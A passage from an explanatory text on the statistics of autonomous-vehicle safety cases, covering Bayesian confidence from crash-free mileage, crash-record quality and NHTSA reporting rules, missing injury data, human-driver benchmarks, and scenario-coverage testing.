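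This choice makes a clean record as uninformative as the assessor's statement allows. Over 20 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.08 at the lower rate and 0.24 at the higher one. The guaranteed confidence in the claim is therefore:

- 0.9 × e^(−0.08) / [0.9 × e^(−0.08) + 0.1 × e^(−0.24)] = 0.91

Driving 20 million death-free miles raises the confidence from 90% to about 91%, so almost all of that confidence comes from the prior. Reaching 95% would take about 93 million such miles, well below the 250 million needed under the rule of three.

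The two distances aren't directly comparable because, as Zhao and colleagues stress, the 95% means something different in each method. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that the claim is true given the prior and the record, whereas in the rule of three it limits how often a clean record would occur if the claim were false. The Bayesian distance is also shorter only if the prior is strong. With 50% prior confidence instead of 90%, the example fleet would need about 368 million miles.

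Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. They considered a company that aims for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The company needs 69 million death-free miles to claim that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers if it has 90% prior confidence that it has met its goal, and 476 million if it has 10%.

The guarantee therefore depends on the 90% being reasonable. The method protects against hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it cannot check the 90% itself. Zhao and colleagues say that supporting strong enough prior beliefs for autonomous vehicles is still an unsolved problem. The evidence behind the 90% must also be separate from the 20 million miles, or the assessor would count the same evidence twice.

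Driving without failures also cannot support a claim stricter than the target. The assessor's statement gives no reason to think the rate is below 0.4 rather than exactly 0.4, so the guaranteed confidence that the rate is 0.3 or lower stays at zero no matter how far the fleet drives.

### What the first death does to the guarantee

Suppose someone dies in a crash as the fleet reaches 20 million miles. The worst-case prior changes, because the method now uses the rates that make one death count most heavily against the claim. It moves the 10% prior probability to 5 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate at which one death in 20 million miles is most likely. It moves the other 90% down to the lowest rate the assessor allows, where a death is least likely.

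If the assessor has set no lower limit on the fatality rate, the method allows a fleet that meets the target to have a rate arbitrarily close to zero. A death would then be practically impossible for such a fleet, so the death must have come from a fleet that missed the target. The guaranteed confidence that the fleet meets the target falls from 91% to zero, and no amount of further driving can restore it.

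An assessor can prevent this by justifying a minimum death rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10^(−15) per mile, reasoning that even a car with perfect software could have a catastrophic tyre or engine failure on a highway. This minimum is so low that it hardly helps. The example fleet's guaranteed confidence would still be below one in a million, and the fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles in total, with no more deaths, to reach 95%.

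A limit of 0.1 per 100 million miles would leave it with 32% and require about 290 million miles. The operator might defend that limit by arguing that some deaths are unavoidable for any car, such as when a truck hits it from behind at a red light. Because the limit makes so much difference, the author should state it before the first death, when there is less temptation to pick a favorable number.

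A single lower limit may not be enough if a system can fail in several ways. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in the car's driving. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on the combined failure rate, the worst-case prior can set a good monitor's rate of missed dangers to zero, and one missed danger then reduces the guarantee to zero. Records that omit the type of failure can hide this problem. The assessor needs a justified lower limit for each type.

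### When past miles stop counting

The Poisson interval and conservative Bayesian inference, as used here, both assume that every mile carries the same risk and that a crash on one mile doesn't make a crash on another more likely. In practice, the software and the mix of conditions must stay the same, and crashes must not share causes. Betschinske and colleagues find similar assumptions in the ISO 21448 example, which also uses the Poisson distribution.

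Software updates violate the first of these. Suppose the current release has driven only 5 million of the fleet's 20 million miles, with 3 of the 12 injury crashes. Its observed rate is still 0.60 per million miles, but the 95% range widens to between 0.12 and 1.75. If it has had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 60 per 100 million miles. An operator that updates its software every month could accumulate many miles without ever having much evidence about the release in use.

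Discarding all earlier miles seems too strict if the update changed only the passenger display. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, unchanging safety system might keep the overall crash rate roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software may also change the kinds of error that the safety system must catch. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, but they cite methods that carry earlier evidence forward if the developer can justify assumptions about improvement. An author who pools miles across releases should justify those assumptions for each significant change.

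Another option is to model the improvement. Zhao and colleagues fitted several reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, occasions when a test driver took over from the software. The models' forecasts differed until the researchers corrected for each model's past errors. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough. If an update made the software much worse, even a model that had predicted well for years would not reflect the change until the next failure.

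Clustered failures make the interval too narrow. If the example fleet's 12 crashes came from four faults that each caused three crashes, the fleet has had only four independent events. Assuming that every fault causes exactly three crashes, we get a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.54 crashes per million miles instead of 0.31 to 1.05. The average is unchanged, but the upper end is much closer to the benchmark. A reviewer should ask whether crashes share a software fault, a junction or a storm.

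Failure-free records can be misleading for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad calculated the guaranteed confidence of an assessor who doubts that failures are independent. As failure-free evidence accumulates, this confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without failures might mean that the system is good or that it has spent a long time in easy conditions, and if the assessor can't rule out the second explanation, more of the same driving eventually stops helping.

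Changed conditions, such as the planned move to freeways, break the assumptions too.

### Building the estimate from the parts

If whole-vehicle miles are too scarce, developers can test components and use the results to calculate the whole system's expected failure rate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away.

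In one illustrative example, the hazard is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane about once every 50 hours of operation. Hitting it would be fatal one time in ten. To keep the death rate from this hazard below one per billion hours, the system must fail to react no more than once in 2 million encounters. Showing that directly would take about 2 million successful trials, which is impractical both on the road and on a test track.

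Werling and colleagues therefore propose three largely separate detection channels, using a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes if at least two channels detect the obstacle. A simpler example about pedestrians shows how much this could reduce the testing needed. Over 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited sample, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

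The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is:

- p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The estimated failure rate is about one in 90,000 encounters, based on only 1,000 encounters. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the method cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, some shared condition blinds at least two sensors. The system's failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that shared failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters without one. Proving independence from data alone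 would therefore eliminate the saving.

Werling and colleagues know this and give examples of shared causes. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. A slippery road can make the steering fail and weaken the braking meant to bring the car to a safe stop. They propose examining each hazard separately, running designed experiments on a test track to find the conditions that affect several components, and including those conditions in the model. They also propose training the sensor channels on separate data. These steps make independence more plausible, but they rely on experts thinking of the right conditions to test.

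Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing road testing and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace driving in the field. Component evidence still seems worth having, because it can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt and can support the prior that conservative Bayesian inference needs. But if the example fleet's assessor is 90% confident because the cars have redundant sensors, that confidence also depends on the sensors failing independently. The author should list the shared causes of failure in the doubt register and say how confident the assessor would be if one of them turned out to matter.

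## Checking the quality of the data

The example fleet's range of 0.31 to 1.05 injury crashes per million miles allows only for chance. It assumes that the counts of 12 injury crashes and 20 million miles are correct. If the operator missed some injuries or miscounted its miles, the true rate could lie outside the range. More driving with the same faulty records would only narrow the range around the wrong rate.

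### Five questions about the records

An author can check a set of crash records by asking five questions in order. The first is whether any events are missing, because nobody can correct an entry that doesn't exist.

| Question | How a gap shows | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record include every event? | Police reports, insurance claims or repair bills match no entry | The fleet looks safer than it is |
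| Are the entries correct? | A second reviewer disagrees with the first, or one crash appears twice | Overlooked injuries make the fleet look safer, and duplicates make it look more dangerous |
| Do they contain enough detail? | Fields are blank or say "unknown" | The fleet looks safer if the analyst treats blanks as harmless |
| Is the exposure known? | The stated mileage differs from the odometers, or includes miles with a human driver | Too many miles make the fleet look safer |
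| Does the comparison data follow the same rules? | The two sources define a crash or an injury differently | If the human count omits more crashes, the fleet looks more dangerous |

Events missing from an operator's log are hard for the operator to find on its own, so it helps to compare the log with a list that someone else compiled. Suppose the log has 12 injury crashes and the operator's insurer has claims from 10, of which 8 are also in the log. If the log includes the same share of all injury crashes, there were about 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total. The true number is probably higher, because severe crashes tend to be on both lists and minor ones on neither.

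Mileage needs checking too. If a safety driver was at the wheel for 2 million of the example fleet's 20 million miles, and all 12 crashes happened in the other 18 million, the driverless crash rate would be 0.67 per million miles instead of 0.60. Mileage in particular conditions is less reliable than total mileage, because someone has to decide which miles count as wet, for example. If only half of the fleet's 0.4 million wet-night miles were actually wet, the observed crash rate on wet nights would double from 2.5 to 5 per million miles, assuming the one crash recorded in those conditions did happen on a wet night.

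### What American companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Car owners have no duty to report. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, with an explanation of their limits, in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

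The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operating domain, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. The company must report a crash on a public road if it was serious enough and the system was active at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributed to a collision between two other vehicles.

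The current thresholds come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
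| A vehicle needs a tow | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated vehicle | No report | No report |

Under the previous version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital trips and crashes involving vulnerable road users. They also had to report every other crash of an automated driving system, however slight. Under the new version, if a human driver bumps a robotaxi at a red light and does $600 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report it unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025),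 by the law firm Sidley, compares the two versions.

The number of reported crashes could therefore fall after June 2025 without any change in the cars. An analyst who wants to follow a fleet across that date should count only crashes that both versions cover. Crashes that put someone in hospital are the most reliable choice, since the damage threshold doesn't apply to them.

NHTSA's order may not require operators to report crashes that cause milder injuries. If a robotaxi is bumped and its passenger only sees her own doctor the next day, the crash need not appear in NHTSA's data. An operator that used the federal threshold for its own injury count would also leave out her injury.

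### The limits NHTSA states

Companies must report what they hear about a crash, even if they have not verified it. The source can be a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. This helps NHTSA learn of crashes early, but first reports can be incomplete or wrong. A company that later receives important new information about a five-day report has to update it, but NHTSA doesn't require the company to look for such information. An injury field could therefore remain "unknown" indefinitely without the company breaking the rules.

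One crash can also produce several reports, because a company updates its first report or two companies have different information. NHTSA tries to link these reports with a shared identifier, but missing or incorrect vehicle numbers can prevent this. An analyst who counts rows in the published file may therefore count some crashes twice.

Companies also differ in how much they can find out about crashes. A robotaxi usually records a crash in detail, and the operator learns of it quickly. A manufacturer of privately owned cars with Level 2 systems may hear about a crash weeks later from the owner, or never. A company with better monitoring may therefore report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them, and ranking companies by their number of reports would penalise it for this.

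Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive, which is the biggest gap for anyone who wants a crash rate. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) explains why NHTSA refused requests to add mileage and independent verification. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It says verification would delay the reports, and NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates. NHTSA also looks at police reports, news stories and complaints to see whether companies have left crashes out.

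This seems reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but it means the published counts cannot by themselves support a claim about risk. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with AI systems in use, because records can be accurate for monitoring and still be unsuitable for comparing systems. The paper also points out that the operator usually has the best data on its own system and an interest in the result, so outsiders need to see how the operator defined and collected the data.

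The operator of the example fleet knows its own mileage and can calculate a crash rate. A reviewer can still check the operator's log against the reports filed with NHTSA, which should include every crash in the log that sent someone to hospital. However, the operator supplied both records, so a crash it never heard about will be missing from both.

An operator can match the two records more easily than an outsider can. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. A reviewer would need the version and operating domain fields to tell whether a crash counts against the claim in the safety case.

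### Counting crashes from news stories

When companies don't have to report incidents, outsiders often rely on news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for driverless cars. It compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI, with collision reports from California. Companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

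The two records had little in common. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

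Abraham and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the dates when each series changed level or trend. It found five changes in the California reports and three in the news-based record. Only two dates matched, so three of the five changes in the California reports did not appear in the news-based record. The researchers think one of these three, in mid-2023, probably reflects the suspension of operations at the robotaxi company Cruise.

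Part of the disagreement may come from differences in scope. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision, while the state's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Still, anyone tracking the safety of driverless cars in California through news stories would have had little idea what the mandatory reports contained.

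News-based records also lag behind events. Incidents entered the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so the most recent months in such a record will tend to look safer than they were. A company's injury log can have the same problem, because people make insurance claims long after a crash. Writers of a safety case could end the counting period several months before the document's date, or use past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If the operator had learned of only 80% of injury crashes within three months in the past, 4 known crashes in the latest quarter would suggest about 5 in total.

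The number of incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, the period for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage data, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers take this as a sign that more driving, not greater danger, was producing the incidents. The apparent fall is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time even if the rate had been constant.

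### Five crashes with unknown injuries

The example fleet has 12 known injury crashes and 5 other crashes with no record of whether anyone was hurt. Using the count of 12 means assuming that none of those five caused an injury. If all five did, there were 17 injury crashes, or 0.85 per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.50 to 1.36.

The upper end of the range determines how much improvement over human drivers the operator can confidently claim. It is 1.05 with 12 crashes, 48% below the human benchmark of 2.0, and 1.36 with 17 crashes, 32% below. Counting the five blank fields as crashes therefore reduces that improvement by a third.

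Unless the operator can explain why the fields are blank, it should give the result with all five unknown records counted as injury crashes. An analyst might instead assume that the unknown records resemble the known ones. If one in ten of the fleet's other crashes caused an injury, the five records would then add about half an injury crash. That estimate may be too low, because records are often incomplete for a reason. Someone who was hurt may have hired a lawyer and stopped talking to the company, for example, which would make the unknown crashes more likely than the others to involve injuries.

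It also helps to ask how inaccurate the records would have to be to change the conclusion. The upper end of the range stays just below 2.0 with 27 injury crashes and exceeds it with 28. The operator could therefore have missed 15 injury crashes, more than it found, and the record would still support the claim that the fleet beats the benchmark. This is a strong defence of the overall claim, but only against errors in the fleet's own count.

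The claim about wet nights is much more fragile because it rests on one known injury crash. If one of the five crashes with unknown outcomes also happened on a wet night and injured someone, the wet-night rate would double to 5 per million, with a range of 0.6 to 18. The author should find out when and where those five crashes happened, even if nobody can establish whether anyone was injured.

The best solution is to find the missing data. The operator could call the passengers, check insurance claims and ask the other drivers. Five phone calls might reduce the uncertainty in the claim about injuries more than driving several million more miles would.

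### Failures logged without their type

A log can include every failure and still lack a detail that the analysis needs. Salako and Muhammad consider this problem for their monitor, which decides whether to intervene in the car's driving. Its log might record each failure but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the type matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor is good and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is bad:

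- A good monitor fails once in 10,000 decisions. Almost all its failures are false alarms, and it misses a danger only once in a million decisions.
- A bad monitor misses a danger once in 1,000 decisions and never raises a false alarm.

The monitor then fails once in 1,000 decisions. If the assessor doesn't know whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence that the monitor is good from 90% to 69%. If it was a missed danger, the confidence should be only 2%, because a good monitor hardly ever misses one. If it was a false alarm, the monitor must be good. The 69% is therefore correct given what the assessor knows, but far from the confidence the assessor should have after learning the type of failure.

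Salako and Muhammad do the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a chosen limit.

The missing detail makes no difference while the monitor has no failures, because there are no failure types to record and the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with either kind of log.

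After one failure, analyses that take the type into account give very different results from those that ignore it. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails. To restore 95% confidence, an analysis that takes the type into account requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one that ignores it requires about a thousandth as many. As the record before the failure gets longer, the first requirement keeps growing, but the second levels off at about 9 billion decisions.

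These figures are easier to picture as miles. If a monitor made ten decisions a second in a car averaging 20 miles per hour, it would make 1,800 decisions per mile. The analysis without types would ask for about 5 million more miles, and the one with types for more than 5 billion. (Decisions a tenth of a second apart are not really independent, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

The thousandfold gap also depends on the assessor having justified a minimum rate for each type of failure, which Salako and Muhammad set at one in a million billion decisions. Without those separate minimums, one failure of known type permanently reduces the guarantee to zero, but under the analysis that ignores type, further driving would still appear able to restore it. There is then no limit to how much that analysis understates the evidence needed.

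### Why a cautious method can still be too optimistic

A method designed to give the lowest justifiable confidence can still give too high a figure, because it finds the worst case only among the assessor's possible prior beliefs and takes the data and the statistical model as given. If the model has only one kind of failure, the worst case cannot include a monitor that almost always fails by false alarm and has just missed a danger. The method's guarantee holds only for analyses that use the same evidence and the same model.

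Salako and Muhammad connect this with earlier work by Popov, who compared two ways of assessing autonomous vehicles. One used conservative Bayesian inference but ignored the vehicle's different operating modes, and the other took the modes into account. The supposedly conservative method did not always give the lower results.

Their remedy is to calculate the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest. For example, two failures of unknown type could be two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. In the simplified example with one failure, the assessor would report 2% instead of 69%. Counting all five of the example fleet's unknown crashes as injuries follows the same principle.

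This rule is safe, but it can make a monitor look worse than it is, because an assessor may have to treat a false alarm as a missed danger. That is a good reason to log the type of each failure from the start, when this is easy, instead of trying to reconstruct it later.

The reliability targets in the study are illustrative. Salako and Muhammad did not derive them directly from the automotive safety standards or connect them to a whole vehicle's accident rate. The thousandfold gap therefore shows how large the error can be, but it should not serve as a correction factor for a real fleet. Missing types are only one kind of poor data, and Salako and Muhammad leave uncertain counts and incorrect labels to future work.

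### Mistakes in the labels

To count a monitor's failures, engineers must first determine what it should have done in each case, which they call the ground truth. If the monitor lets the car continue and nothing else intervenes, the recording shows what happened next. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they expect other road users to behave.

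Labelling mistakes can outnumber rare failures even when the error rate is low. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If one label in 10,000 were wrong, the log would have about five wrong labels and only four failures. Most of the wrong labels would make correct decisions look like failures, because nearly all the decisions were correct.

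Checking the data can itself introduce bias. If the developer re-examines only the four recorded failures, it may find that some were not failures, but it will never find a real failure that was labelled as correct, so the measured failure rate can fall but not rise. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the decisions labelled as correct, and the reviewers would not know the original labels. The author should report how often the reviewers disagreed.

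### Crashes that human drivers don't report

Police records miss many crashes between human drivers. NHTSA commissioned a telephone survey, completed in 2010, that collected data on 2,299 crashes, 697 of which police did not know about. After weighting the answers, the researchers estimated that about 30% of crashes go unreported. The estimate from a similar 1981 survey was 47%. Most crashes in both surveys only damaged property, but some of the unreported ones caused injuries.

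NHTSA includes unreported crashes when it estimates the national cost of crashes. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives totals of 4.5 million people injured and 23 million vehicles damaged in 2019, counting both reported and unreported crashes. A benchmark that uses only police records leaves out the unreported crashes, so it makes human drivers look safer than they are and a robotaxi fleet that logs every minor injury look worse by comparison.

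The correction is simple if the unreported share is known. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the example benchmark of 2.0 per million covers 68% of the total, and the full rate is 2.0 / 0.68, or about 2.9 per million.

The benchmark depends heavily on the assumed share. It would be about 2.4 at 15% and about 3.8 at 47%. An author should use an estimate for injury crashes, because people are more likely to settle a crash privately if nobody was hurt. The survey's 30% covers crashes of every kind, so it does not confirm the 32% even though the two figures are close.

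This correction and the five unknown records affect the result in opposite directions. The table gives the improvement over human drivers at the upper end of the fleet's 95% range.

| Injury crashes in the fleet | Rate per million miles | Below a benchmark of 2.0 | Below a benchmark of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (all unknown records harmless) | 0.60 (0.31 to 1.05) | 48% | 64% |
| 17 (all unknown records injuries) | 0.85 (0.50 to 1.36) | 32% | 54% |

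The fleet beats the benchmark in every case, so the basic claim holds even if the data are poor. But an operator could choose any of the four figures, which range from 32% to 64%, as its headline. It seems best to lead with 32%, which needs no assumption about unreported human crashes, and to give the other three alongside it.

Raising the benchmark also changes the claim, which was about injury crashes that police record. The operator could keep the original wording and count only the fleet's crashes that police recorded. If there were 9 of these, the rate would be 0.45 per million, and the upper end of its range would be 57% below 2.0. This avoids guessing the unreported share, but it assumes that police are equally likely to record a robotaxi's crash and a human driver's. They may record more of the robotaxi crashes, because the cars have cameras and a company is accountable for them.

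A reviewer should be most suspicious of a safety case that claims the 64% figure, because the operator can only reach that figure by assuming that police miss a third of the injuries in other people's crashes and that it has missed none in its own.

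## Reporting what the evidence does not cover

Correcting the example fleet's records makes its crash count more accurate, but only for the conditions the cars have driven in. The rate of 0.60 injury crashes per million miles is an average over the fleet's miles, 98% of which were in daylight or dry weather.

### Counting the evidence in each condition

A safety case shows where its evidence is thin by dividing the operating domain into conditions and tabulating the miles and crashes in each. A condition should have its own row if it could change the risk and the operator's logs show which miles were driven in it. The table also needs rows for conditions in which the operator plans to drive but hasn't yet, because the logs don't include them.

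| Condition | Miles | Injury crashes | 95% range per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, except at night in rain | 19.6 million | 11 | 0.28 to 1.00 | Lower |
| City streets at night in rain | 0.4 million | 1 | 0.06 to 13.9 | Unknown |
| Freeways | 0 | None | No upper limit | Unknown |

Even with no more injury crashes, the fleet would need about 2.8 million wet-night miles, seven times what it has now, before the upper end of the wet-night range fell below 2.0.

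A high crash rate on wet nights would be hard to detect from the overall average, because wet nights are a small share of the driving. Even if both city rates were at the top of their ranges, the fleet would average only about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Multiplying 0.60 by next year's 200 million miles would also assume that freeways are as safe as city streets.

Dividing the domain too finely causes a different problem, because chance variation can look like real differences between conditions. Suppose the author splits the 20 million miles into 20 conditions of a million miles each, and the true rate is 0.60 injury crashes per million miles in all of them. About 11 conditions would then have no injury crashes, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one condition had three or more, making the system look worse than human drivers there. The author should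 therefore choose the conditions before looking at where the crashes happened, and publish the results for every condition.

### Choosing the hard cases for testing

Developers can fill some gaps in the evidence by choosing what to test. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes a way to do this for software that detects pedestrians in camera images. Hüger asked a language model to suggest risky conditions, reviewed the list by hand and kept six: night, pedestrians close to vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each condition has a weight, and an image's score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it. The highest-scoring images become the test set.

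Hüger selected three sets of 200 images from 1,000 taken by a car's front camera. He chose one set at random, one by simple rules and one by risk score, and ran the same detector on each without retraining it. An image counted as a critical failure if the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the image belonged to at least one of the six conditions. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random set, 35.0% of the rule-based set and 98.5% of the risk-score set.

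The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none of the six conditions and so could not count as critical failures however badly the detector did. A typical random set could therefore score at most about 37%. Since the random set reached 34%, roughly nine in ten of its eligible images must have contained a missed pedestrian. Picking 200 eligible images at random, without weights, would probably have scored over 90%.

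The detector was also a very small model that missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set, so finding failures was easy. Hüger says the measure is not an unbiased estimate of performance. It shows how many failures staff will find if they have time to inspect only 200 images, which is useful, but a reader could easily mistake 98.5% for a failure rate on the road.

The labels also have a weakness, because the software identified crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles from the detector's own output. If the detector found nobody in a clear daytime image, the image got no label, and any pedestrians it had missed were not counted. Hüger acknowledges that such labels can miss what the detector misses. He checked for misses using the dataset's own pedestrian annotations, but this check did not cover images without a label.

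Night and glare remained almost untested. Of the 1,000 images, two were taken at night and three had glare. The risk-based set included both night images but none of the glare images. Glare had a weight of 0.11, while 249 images contained small pedestrians and scored at least 0.15, so an image with glare alone could not reach the top 200. Hüger gave glare a low weight because it was rare in this pool, but this excluded one of the conditions that most needed evidence. He suggests adding quotas for each condition in future.

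His reporting rule seems more valuable than the selection method. The developer publishes the measured result and lists with it every important condition that the test hardly covered. For this detector, the developer would report the 98.5% with a note that the test set had two night images and none with glare. Even if the detector had found every pedestrian in both night images, it could still fail on as many as 78% of night images, at 95% confidence.

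The rule leaves the author to decide how much evidence is too little. For the example fleet, a sensible test is whether the range for a condition is narrow enough to settle the claim about it. The range for wet nights fails that test because it includes the benchmark.

### What a coverage score shows

Many developers count scenarios rather than miles or images. A scenario is a short sequence of events, such as another car cutting in. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes several measures, including how many of the possible scenarios and how many of the system's requirements the tests have covered. Software testers have long used such scores to decide when to stop testing.

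A high coverage score can be weak evidence of safety. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports "100% coverage" of vehicle speed because its more than 1,000 tests included all seven speed bands. This shows that the car drove at least once in each band, but not whether it avoided a collision, how common those speeds are in traffic, or whether the testers combined each speed with bad weather.

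Combinations of conditions are the main difficulty. Five factors with five values each give 3,125 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes as few as 25 tests. They can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after trying less than 1% of the combinations. These tests may miss a fault that occurs only when rain, darkness and a cyclist are present together.

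Someone also has to label what happened in each drive. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, automates this labeling using a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict from a large study of human drivers. People label some ten-second clips, a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a small model learns to predict those labels from data the car's sensors have already processed. This makes it easy to find out which listed conflicts a fleet has rarely encountered. But the small model can reproduce the large model's mistakes, and a list based on human drivers may omit conflicts that only a driverless car would cause.

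### When to stop testing

Several researchers who worked on conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars have also studied scenario-based testing. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that this method has no sound rule for when to stop and gives no estimate of residual risk, even at 100% coverage. One reason is that speed, distance and rainfall vary continuously, so the number of scenarios depends on where testers draw the boundaries. A developer can raise its coverage by using wider speed bands.

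To calculate the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving, a safety analyst multiplies the failure rate in each tested condition by that condition's share of real driving, then adds up the products. A fleet's average crash rate is the same kind of sum. If the fleet crashes more often on wet nights than at other times, its average rises when wet nights become more common, even if both rates stay the same.

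A coverage score contains neither the rates nor the shares. The shares also need care because conditions tend to occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that developers should allow for this under ISO 21448. For example, low sun dazzles cameras in the morning and evening, when traffic is often heavy. Multiplying the share of driving in low sun by the share in heavy traffic would understate how often the car faces both.

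Scenario tests may not be the best way to find faults. Suppose a fault affects one condition out of 100 and makes the car fail in 1% of encounters with that condition. A tester who runs 10,000 tests, 100 in each condition, has a 63% chance of triggering it. Another tester draws 10,000 encounters at random from ordinary driving. If the condition makes up 0.1% of driving, about ten encounters will involve it, and the chance of triggering the fault is about 10%. If it makes up 10%, about 1,000 encounters will involve it, and the fault is almost certain to appear.

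Zhao and colleagues express this comparison as the failure probability expected to remain after testing and repair. Let q be the probability that the fault causes a failure in a random encounter, t the number of random tests, and d₁ the chance that one test in condition 1 reveals the fault, with t₁ tests there:

- after random tests: q × (1 − q)^t
- after scenario tests: q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × …, with one term for each condition

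The formulas assume that engineers completely fix every fault they find and introduce no new ones. Neither kind of testing is always better. Scenario tests work better when faults appear only in rare conditions, but those faults also cause fewer failures. Zhao and colleagues cite an IBM study in which over 60% of software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing hundreds of these might hardly improve safety.

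This argument is weaker where a rare failure would kill someone, because the formulas give equal weight to all failures of the chosen type. Scenario tests in a simulator or on a test track also don't endanger the public. It seems best to use scenario tests to find faults and a representative sample of driving to estimate the remaining risk, and to state in the safety case which method produced each result.

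Two proposals from 2026 try to supply a stopping rule. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that testers continue until the failure rate in every tracked condition has a narrow enough confidence interval. This at least expresses coverage in numbers that bear on risk, but it requires many tests. A condition needs about 190 tests without a failure to narrow the interval to one percentage point either way. With 3,125 combinations, that comes to nearly 600,000 tests, and the car could still be failing in up to 2% of encounters in any of them.

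*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing in a learned simulator. Testers can stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, and no required condition has a coverage gap. The user sets all the tolerances. A weakness is that new failures will also stop appearing if the simulator keeps producing similar traffic. Whether simulated results match real driving is a separate question about the test's validity.

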